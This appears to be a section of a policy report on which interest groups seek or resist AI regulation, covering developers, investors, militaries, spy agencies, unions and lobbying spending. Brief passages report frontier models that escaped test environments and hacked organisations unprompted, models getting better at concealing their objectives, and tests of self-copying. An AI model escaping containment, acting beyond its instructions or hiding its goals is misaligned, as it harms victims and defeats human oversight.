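### Open-weight developers, venture capital and business users

Open-weight developers let anyone download and modify their models' weights, and make money from hosting, support or other products. They cannot recall a model once it is public, so a licence that the state could revoke, or a duty to shut down a dangerous model, could end open-weight releases. The Bank of England sees open models as a danger because users can remove their safeguards more easily, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

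Venture capital firms own stakes in many young companies that can't afford a compliance department. Andreessen Horowitz, the most vocal of these firms, wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. In written evidence to the House of Lords in 2023, it claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, which is that nobody can fully explain why a model behaves as it does. That was untrue. By contrast, Anthropic warned in its S-1, a filing over which investors can sue, that it might become less able to measure how well aligned its models are (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

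Ordinary businesses want cheap, reliable models, and they want someone else to be liable when the models fail. In July 2025, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked the Commission to delay parts of the AI Act by two years. Smaller firms can have the opposite interest. During the negotiations over the act, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted duties on the makers of large models, so that the small companies building products with them would not bear the cost of compliance.

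The table gives the latest public position of each group's most prominent members. "Quiet" means that they have said little.

| | Testing | Transparency | Licensing | Chip and weight controls | Training limits | International agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developers** | For, mostly if voluntary | Split; prefer one national rule | Mostly against since 2025 | Split | Three chief executives for a slowdown | For cooperation on safety |
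| **Chipmakers** | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Against export limits | Quiet, but would lose sales | Quiet |
| **Cloud companies** | For, if voluntary | Accept | Microsoft for in 2023 | Split | Quiet | For common standards |
| **Open-weight developers** | Wary | Split | Against | Against limits on publishing weights | Against | Quiet |
| **Venture capital** | Against compulsion | Light federal rules only | Against | Against limits on publishing weights | Against | Quiet |
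| **Business users** | Quiet | Want fewer or later duties | Mostly quiet | Quiet | Quiet | For common standards |

### Whether incumbents want rules that shut out rivals

Critics of AI regulation, especially venture capitalists, often claim that the leading developers want it to keep out competitors. Microsoft's and OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 fits this claim. So does OpenAI's suggestion, in a March 2025 submission, that allied countries ban Chinese models that create security risks. Such a ban might be justified, but it would also remove some of OpenAI's cheapest competition.

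Two Californian bills are harder to reconcile with the claim that incumbents seek regulation to keep out start-ups. SB 1047, in 2024, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so start-ups would mostly have escaped it. The bill therefore offered incumbents little protection from start-ups, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a transparency bill that became law. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they burden large firms more than new entrants.

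OpenAI's change of mind on licensing also counts against the simple version of Stigler's theory. Licensing would keep out newcomers better than any other measure, and OpenAI had at least as many competitors to fear in 2025 as in 2023. A cynic could reply that OpenAI risked nothing by supporting a licence in 2023, because Congress was unlikely to create one. If so, the company's early statements are poor evidence of what it wanted, and they cannot be used as proof of attempted capture either.

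Leading developers support rules they already largely follow, provided that the rules also bind their rivals and come from one government. They tend to fight legal liability and any official power to stop a release. If they cannot avoid such a power, they want it to be predictable. PYMNTS reported that after the restrictions of June 2026, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some of the leading AI companies, asked for a formal process instead of "a one-off license process". Developers are therefore useful allies for a government that wants testing and transparency, but it cannot rely on their support if it also wants the power to block releases.

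### Shareholders, lenders and savers

Investors' interests depend on what they hold. A shareholder can gain many times the original investment but can lose no more than all of it, so a risky strategy may look attractive. A lender can at best recover the loan with interest, and so cares more about avoiding disaster. A pension saver with shares across the whole market would lose if AI projects failed, but also if an AI catastrophe damaged every other company. Lenders and savers therefore have more reason than a single company's shareholders to want precautions. But lenders also rely on the borrowers' revenue for repayment, so they have a reason to dislike a pause in AI development.

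The Bank of England estimates that the biggest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Morningstar reports that these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. The sector, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, and warned that it made trouble in one market more likely to spread to others.

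Frontier developers are also turning to the stock market. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Ordinary shareholders have little power over its safety policy, because a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company. Its commitments to buy computing power may constrain it more. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, about six times the company's cash, and it can hardly pay for them without rapid growth.

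OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026, and Altman cited safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). It now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. Money may be part of the reason for the delay. The company has cut its current fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*.

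### The sell-off after the midterms

On 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the Nasdaq index fell 5.52 per cent. Its companies lost about $2.5 trillion in value, according to KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*. An index of chipmakers dropped 12.3 per cent, its worst day in more than six years. Many investors blamed the election, particularly the new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a temporary moratorium on data centres.

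Investors seem to have expected slower growth, not an end to the boom. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology, estimated that at least a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the US would now never be built. Ives still expected the big technology companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027.

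A fall in price reflects both how much more likely a policy has become and how much damage it would do, and nobody can observe the two separately. The chipmakers' loss of about 12 per cent is equally consistent with a rise of 25 percentage points in the probability of restrictions that would halve their value and a rise of 60 points in the probability of restrictions that would cut it by a fifth.

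Other things were also moving share prices that week. Qualcomm had just missed its forecasts and blamed expensive memory chips, as Intel had a week earlier. Investors had doubted for months that spending on AI would pay off soon. Musk's companies fell sharply, partly because he had spent heavily on Republican candidates and investors feared Democratic scrutiny, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). The timing also fits poorly with a purely political explanation. The Nasdaq rose by 1.44 per cent on Wednesday, when investors already knew the result, so the two-day loss was only 4.2 per cent. By Thursday's close the index was roughly 12 per cent below its peak of 6 October, which implies that about two-thirds of the decline came before the result was known. Expectations of a Democratic victory may have caused some of that earlier decline.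 But Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in the week of Anthropic's flotation, when there was no election.

The election probably mattered, since shares in chipmakers and data-centre companies were already falling on Wednesday while the rest of the market rose. Interest rates don't explain Thursday's fall, because government bond yields also fell. But the sell-off is not evidence of what investors think of measures against catastrophic risk. Companies that sell chips fell much further than those that buy them, as one would expect if investors feared a halt to construction. At midday on Thursday, Nvidia was down 8 per cent and Microsoft 2.8 per cent. A law on testing or incident reporting would barely change how many chips anyone buys. Anthropic and OpenAI had the most to lose from such a law, and neither had publicly traded shares that day.

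The six measures do not include a moratorium on data centres. A moratorium might slow training by accident, or move the work abroad. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that week that every large cloud company was considering building outside the United States.

### Whether fear of a crash makes governments reluctant to slow AI

AI investment has become a major source of American growth, and many people own AI shares through their pensions without having chosen them. In terms of selectorate theory, a coalition of millions therefore has some stake in the interests of a few companies. Spread over 155 million voters, $2.5 trillion comes to about $16,000 each, but the richest tenth of Americans own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. For the other voters the figure would be roughly $2,000, much of it in retirement accounts. That is still far more than the $13 per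 supporter that a billion-dollar testing regime would cost a president's coalition, so few voters would support testing if they believed it would cause a crash.

Fear of a crash can also be a reason to slow down. The investment analyst Ed Yardeni welcomed the obstacles to new data centres because he thought it better to let air out of the bubble than to let it burst. On the Wednesday after the election, shares in Amazon, Meta and Google rose partly because some investors thought restrictions would save those companies money. Bank of England officials count the difficulty of controlling AI agents among the threats to financial stability, which gives the Bank a reason to want safer models. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, has also warned that weaker public trust in AI could threaten stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*.

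Governments have not acted as if they had to protect share prices. The Trump administration restricted new models in June 2026 even though this threatened companies' profits, as the former official Saif Khan complained. When Jonathan Reynolds rejected a British AI law, he cited the risk of losing access to models, not the effect on markets. Fear of a crash probably protects spending on chips and data centres more than it prevents testing or transparency requirements, which cost little by comparison. It would deter governments most from limiting training, and such a limit will become more expensive to impose the longer companies borrow on the assumption that none is coming.

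### Disclosure and liability

Companies have a legal reason to be candid in securities filings, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements. Anthropic used about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its filing to describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that its models had become better at concealing their objectives. OpenAI will have to make similar disclosures when it goes public, so any delay in listing also delays that duty.

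Warnings to investors do less for safety than their wording suggests. A company that has warned its investors is harder to sue, so lawyers include almost every danger they can think of. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Caution can also be a financial risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

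Liability for harm gives companies a more direct reason to be careful, but only up to a point. If an accident has probability p and causes harm H, a company with assets A expects to pay at most

p × min(H, A)

If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, society should be willing to pay up to $100 billion to remove the risk. The company's expected loss is only $10 billion, because it can lose no more than it is worth. Compulsory insurance often narrows such gaps in other industries, because insurers demand precautions before covering a risk. Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

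## What militaries, security services and workers ask for

Militaries and intelligence agencies buy AI from the companies that their governments regulate, and they also advise on the regulations. They seldom take public positions on bills, so their directives, contract terms and officials' speeches are the best evidence of what they want. Political appointees sign many of these documents, so an order from a defence minister may reflect the leader's wishes more than the generals'. The demands of unions and campaign groups are easier to identify because they publish them.

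### Militaries

The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for faster military adoption of AI in a January 2026 strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wants the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to make this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. He wrote that the United States must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He also listed some testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to rapid use, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

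Rival armies, like rival AI developers, have reason to rush because they fear falling behind. An army with outdated equipment may lose a war, not just customers, and its commanders can't be sure how far the other side has got. No legislature can bind both the American and Chinese armies, so the equivalent of Amodei's proposed law would be a treaty. This would be hard to verify because inspectors can't count software as they count missiles. At a conference in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles for military AI. Britain, France and Germany endorsed them, but the United States and China did not.

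Armies also dislike suppliers' conditions. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. Many people saw the rule on contracts as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

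These terms have a mixed effect on catastrophic risk. If a developer discovered after delivery that its model deceives users in certain situations, a remote off-switch would let it withdraw the model within minutes. Otherwise it would have to convince the Pentagon to stop using it, and the Pentagon might be in the middle of an operation. But a hacker or a reckless executive could also use an off-switch, and few voters would want a private company to have a veto over their country's defence. A clause allowing any lawful use also makes the law the only restraint, and so far the law barely covers frontier models in war.

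Armies have strong reasons to want reliable AI, since a system that disobeys or misidentifies targets may kill their own soldiers. Trump's memorandum requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. This is close to what AI researchers call alignment, and agencies must prioritise research on it. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security systems. This work could make civilian models safer too, if the agencies share it.

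It is unclear how the January strategy and the June memorandum fit together. The simplest reading is that the Pentagon wants dependable systems but doesn't want to wait for them. Because a board can waive testing rules, the Pentagon will probably put speed ahead of dependability when the two conflict.

Protecting model weights involves less of a trade-off, because the military's interest and the public's nearly coincide. An army gains nothing if a rival steals its country's best model, and theft would also spread dangerous abilities to people with fewer scruples or weaker safeguards. The memorandum directs the defence and intelligence agencies to help willing developers vet staff, share intelligence on threats, rehearse attacks and secure data centres. It also covers distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers.

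They disagree most about autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for a modest revision and pointed out that nobody could agree on what an autonomous weapon was. Some legislators want firmer rules, and a Senate panel approved a bill that would require a way for operators to intervene or shut a weapon down, and records of how it selected its targets (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today).

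The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Pentagon leaders want Congress to grant the command special powers, but if Congress does not act, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, can delegate existing ones, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command will mainly work on cheap drones, most of which do not need a frontier model. Another of Hegseth's projects, Agent Network, is more relevant to losing control of frontier AI, because it will develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

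European defence ministries also want AI quickly but use more cautious language. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended a rapid shift towards AI and autonomy in conventional forces, and the government promised £1 billion to connect sensors and weapons in a "digital targeting web" by 2027. The Ministry of Defence's November 2024 rules on dependable AI require project teams to manage a system's risks throughout its life. The European Commission's defence white paper of March 2025 listed AI among the gaps that member states most need to fill. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, so civilian regulators have no authority over them.

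### Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies

An intelligence agency that sees a model early can repair its own country's networks before attackers have the same tool, and can look for weaknesses in other countries' networks. "We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the deputy director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), said in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The *New York Times* had reported that the NSA was trying out Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for both purposes, and that the foreign targets included networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

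British officials make the defensive case for frontier AI. Paul Chichester, director of operations at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the government was finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which also conducts operations against foreign networks.

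Agencies that both attack and defend have to decide what to do when they find a flaw. They can tell the software's maker, who will repair it, or keep quiet and use it. In a much simplified form, keeping quiet is worthwhile if

V > q × D

where V is the value of using the flaw, q is the chance that an adversary finds it too, and D is the damage that the adversary would then do. If V is 10 and D is 100, secrecy makes sense only while q is below 10 per cent. A model that anyone can use raises q for every flaw it is able to find, so the spread of frontier AI should push agencies towards disclosure. In the weeks before a model's release, however, q is still low for flaws that only this model can find. Early access is therefore worth more to an agency that also attacks.

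Agencies also have reasons to keep their test results secret. A report on exactly how a model breaks into a power company's network would help criminals, and a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA administers classified benchmarks and its director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the testing framework a month after officials completed it in August.

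The secrecy has extended to CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian testing centre, which stopped publishing its findings in 2026. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who told it to stop, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials complained that the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. This looks like the bargaining between agencies that Allison described, with the Treasury and the National Cyber Director taking influence from Commerce.

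Some people concerned with security want the government to publish its AI research. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published research helped companies and independent testers, and that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

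By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent head. Its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell which is happening, and voters can't punish the government for ignoring its warnings. Secret testing can still reduce risk if officials act on the results.

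The White House told developers in August that the voluntary scheme also excludes open-weight models. This is an odd gap for a security programme, since developers can't withdraw these models after release. A spy agency may gain little from early access, because it can study a released model without the developer's permission. The public would gain more, since testing can only delay or prevent a release if it happens beforehand.

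### Cyberattack first, loss of control later

Security agencies in both countries have mostly treated AI as a tool that enemies use. In its assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give more states and criminals the means to break into networks. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. In a May 2025 press release, the NCSC added that developers would "almost certainly" put speed before security, meaning a probability of at least 95 per cent, even though the government was courting the industry at the time.

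The American priorities are similar. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the centre CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The NSA's classified tests are even narrower, focusing on hacking. Neither programme gives prominence to loss of control.

One explanation is that security services exist to watch adversaries. A model that acts against its developer's wishes has no foreign sponsor, so it is not clear who is responsible for that risk. Another is that the agencies have far more experience with cyberattacks than with models that disobey their developers.

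This began to change in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their test environments and hacked several organisations without being told to. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the incidents a "serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose" and asked for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026). A cyber agency can take such incidents seriously without adopting a new theory of AI risk, because to the victim an escaped model looks much like any other intruder.

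Britain's AI Security Institute pays more attention to loss of control than the other agencies do. In 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, and its trends report that December included tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers. It also works with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems and detect threats, the subject of the institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

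Tests for hacking ability also give some protection against loss of control, since a model that can't break into computers would find it harder to escape. But the danger depends partly on what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to do anything. A government that relied on the NSA's benchmarks would know rather little about that, because they measure what a model can do when asked.

### Unions

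Unions mainly ask for control over how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, has 64 affiliated unions with nearly 15 million members. The principles in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) call for workers to have a say in the research, development and deployment of workplace systems, for collective bargaining over their use, and for deterrent penalties for employers. A letter described in *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly) asked the Trump administration to build the principles into its policy and purchasing.

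The Teamsters, who represent many American lorry drivers, want a trained human on board every heavy self-driving vehicle, both to protect jobs and to prevent road accidents. California's legislature passed a bill requiring this in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) published a model AI bill in 2024. It would give workers a right to an explanation and a human review when software makes important decisions about them, and would require employers to consult staff before introducing such software. In August 2025 the TUC also asked ministers to attach conditions on jobs and workers' rights to public funding for AI. The European Trade Union Confederation wants an EU directive on algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor or dismiss people. It wants a human to stay in control, meaning a manager whom a worker can challenge, which is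 very different from what AI safety researchers mean by nearly the same words.

The word "safety" causes the same confusion. The AFL-CIO has a task force to fight for "strong AI safety policy" in the states, but much of what it seeks under that heading concerns surveillance, discrimination and dismissal. A count of "AI safety" bills with union support would exaggerate how much unions do about catastrophic risk. Their interest in jobs could still slow the adoption of AI in a few industries, but this would limit the training of frontier models only if developers lost a lot of revenue.

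### When unions and safety groups agree

Opposition to preemption has been the easiest cause for them to share. A federal ban on state AI laws would remove both workplace rules and frontier rules, so each side can oppose it without supporting the other's programme. In a letter to members of the House in November 2025, the AFL-CIO (2025) said that preemption would strip communities of the power to protect "workers and the general public", and noted that the Senate had rejected an earlier version by 99 votes to 1. The Teamsters had also opposed that version.

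Broad letters can also bring together labor groups and groups concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) is about workplace harms, but the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, signed it in May 2026. It gave up nothing by signing and may have gained some goodwill for its own bills.

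Union support for AI safety bills is rarer and reveals more about a union's priorities. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill concerned catastrophic harm and not digital replicas of actors. Performers were already in conflict with AI companies over the use of their voices and faces, which made a bill those companies opposed attractive. Whistleblower protection is another cause that unions and AI safety advocates can naturally share, because it protects employees.

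A union is likely to help with a frontier AI bill if the bill contains something for its members, or if helping does the union no harm and wins it an ally. Training limits meet neither condition. They would threaten the construction of data centres, and the building trades unions, which belong to the AFL-CIO, want those jobs. Nurses and office workers in the same federation may fear the AI that the data centres will run, so its leaders have a good reason to avoid taking a side on training limits.

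The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill of June 2026, was a harder test of the alliance. It would require large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements. In return, it would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. A union that cared only about the workplace could have accepted that bargain, because many rules on monitoring and dismissing workers concern how AI is used.

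Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that AI safety organisations nevertheless objected at once. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but rejected the deal, complaining among other things that state laws did more for children and consumers. Both may simply trust the states more than Congress. But safety groups have few members and depend on allies with more, so they would also weaken themselves by accepting a deal that those allies saw as a betrayal.

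### Other organised groups

Parents' and child-safety groups have probably had more influence in Washington than other groups with similar budgets. They want age checks, limits on companion chatbots, and the right to sue when a child is harmed. In the summer of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise on preemption, objecting that it would let technology companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives. Within hours, the Senate voted 99–1 against preemption. The groups had helped to save state frontier AI laws, though most of them had never campaigned for those laws.

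Blackburn's state is also home to much of the American music industry. Musicians, writers and film-makers want developers to ask permission to train on their works, pay for them and disclose which ones they used. In Britain, Elton John and Paul McCartney joined a campaign for disclosure in 2025, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted to require it against the government's wishes. These are demands for transparency, but a list of copyrighted songs is little help in judging whether a model is dangerous.

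Religious leaders have spoken more directly about catastrophe but have so far had less effect on legislation. Pope Francis called for a binding treaty on AI in his message for the start of 2024, and in January 2025 a Vatican note described autonomous weapons as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

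Civil-liberties groups mostly want limits on the state. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC says Trump's memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights. Opponents of local data centres care about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and several have taken the issue to the ballot.

Each entry in the table below gives the general direction of a group whose members often disagree.

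| | Testing | Transparency | Licensing | Chip and weight controls | Training limits | International agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Militaries** | For, if it doesn't delay them | Wary about their own uses | Quiet | For | US against slowing down | Europeans for principles; US wary |
| **Intelligence and cyber agencies** | For, and early | To the state, less to the public | Quiet | For | Quiet | For, mainly with allies |
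| **Unions** | For workplace systems | For, especially to workers | Quiet | Quiet | Mostly quiet | Quiet |
| **Child-safety groups** | For products children use | For | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| **Creative industries** | Quiet | For, on training data | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| **Religious groups** | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Some for | Vatican for a treaty |
| **Data-centre opponents** | Quiet | On energy and water | Quiet | Quiet | Only by blocking buildings | Quiet |
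| **AI safety organisations** | For | For | Many for | For | Some for | For |

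## Lobbying records

Lobbying records help show how hard groups are trying to get what they ask for, because they give some idea of who spends money and time persuading officials. The requests themselves reveal little about this. The records are most detailed in the United States. The European Union and Britain publish less, and China publishes almost nothing.

### What each government makes public

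Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must report to Congress within 20 days of the end of each quarter. It must disclose its total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, the subjects and bills it discussed, its lobbyists' names, and which chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted, but it doesn't have to disclose which side it took.

Outside lobbying firms file a separate report for each client. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, for example, registered Anthropic as a client. A company's own total should already include what it pays such firms, so adding the two counts some money twice. The law generally covers only people who make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying.

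Organisations on the EU Transparency Register report a yearly estimate of their lobbying costs, within a range, and the laws they are trying to influence. Senior Commission officials are not allowed to meet unregistered lobbyists. Commissioners, Commission managers and members of the European Parliament also publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists. National ministers negotiating in the Council mostly don't have to publish such lists, so the records are thinnest for bargaining between member states.

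Britain's register covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. It lists the clients but not the fees. A company's own staff can lobby without registering. Every quarter, government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words about the purpose. These lists leave out most meetings that outside organisations have with officials and political advisers.

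China has no equivalent of any of these. The closest substitute is probably the list of companies and institutes printed in each national technical standard, which shows who helped draft it but not what they wanted.

### Spending in Washington

The two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, initially spent little on lobbying. OpenAI first lobbied the federal government in 2023, spending $260,000 that year and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and about $3.1 million over the whole year, based on quarterly totals that the website LegiList copies from federal filings.

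Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending grew quickly in 2026. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million respectively. Nvidia spent $1.25 million that quarter, Google $3.57 million, Amazon $4.36 million and Meta $5.99 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The eight largest defence contractors together spent $19.68 million, over six times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

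The newest filings, from October 2026, cover July to September. Meta again spent the most among the large technology companies, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

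That total is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. A rise of 23 per cent to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the three companies' own filings for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have included the fees of outside firms. If the companies' own totals also grew by 23 per cent, they came to about $5.4 million in the third quarter. The trend is upward on either count.

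Counts of lobbyists depend less on accounting than spending totals do. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026). The figure comes from Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that the number rose to 324 by the second quarter. Of these, 31 worked for outside firms and represented at least two of the six companies, even though the companies disagree about regulation.

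Issue One's daily averages for lobbying spending in 2025 and 2026 are not comparable. It reported that eight companies spent $36 million in the first half of 2025, or $320,000 a day (Minkin 2025, *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*). Its 2026 figure was $41.8 million for a somewhat larger group, or $230,000 a day. The daily average fell even though total spending did not, because the 2025 average appears to divide by about 112 days, perhaps the days on which Congress sat, while the 2026 average uses every calendar day.

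### Who pays for AI lobbying

The widely quoted figure of almost $130 million for AI lobbying in 2025 comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. It totals what outside lobbying firms earned from clients of every kind, including some that oppose the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, paid lobbyists more than $1 million, and a society of composers and music publishers paid outside firms more than Anthropic did.

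The estimate includes some lobbying that isn't about AI, because Bloomberg's analysts searched the filings for keywords including "self-driving", "smart glasses" and "internet of things", and counted a client's whole payment even if AI was one of several subjects. It also leaves out companies' own lobbying departments, which do much of the lobbying for Meta and Google.

A later Bloomberg article, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026), put AI lobbying revenue at more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent on a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million the earlier analysis reported for the last quarter of 2025 and called a record. The two sources' figures can't belong to the same series, so the difference between $37.2 million and $53 million doesn't show that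 spending jumped by two-fifths in three months.

More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, according to a report by the consumer group Public Citizen described in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). Most of them represented businesses. Anthropic, which spends more than OpenAI, lobbies for export controls and compulsory testing, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But the money behind rules on frontier AI is small compared with the lobbying budgets of Meta, Amazon and Google, although most of those budgets go on other issues.

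### Brussels and London

Companies' declarations in the EU register cover their lobbying of the EU institutions on all subjects. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and its German partner LobbyControl added up the digital industry's declarations. In October 2025 they put the total at €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023. Meta declared about €10 million, the most of any company. The two groups counted the equivalent of 890 full-time digital lobbyists, more than the European Parliament's 720 members.

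The groups that compile these totals want tighter limits on lobbying, and that influences what they choose to count. Their "digital industry" category includes telecoms and software firms that have no interest in frontier AI. However, the totals are based on the companies' own declarations, and a company gains little by exaggerating its lobbying.

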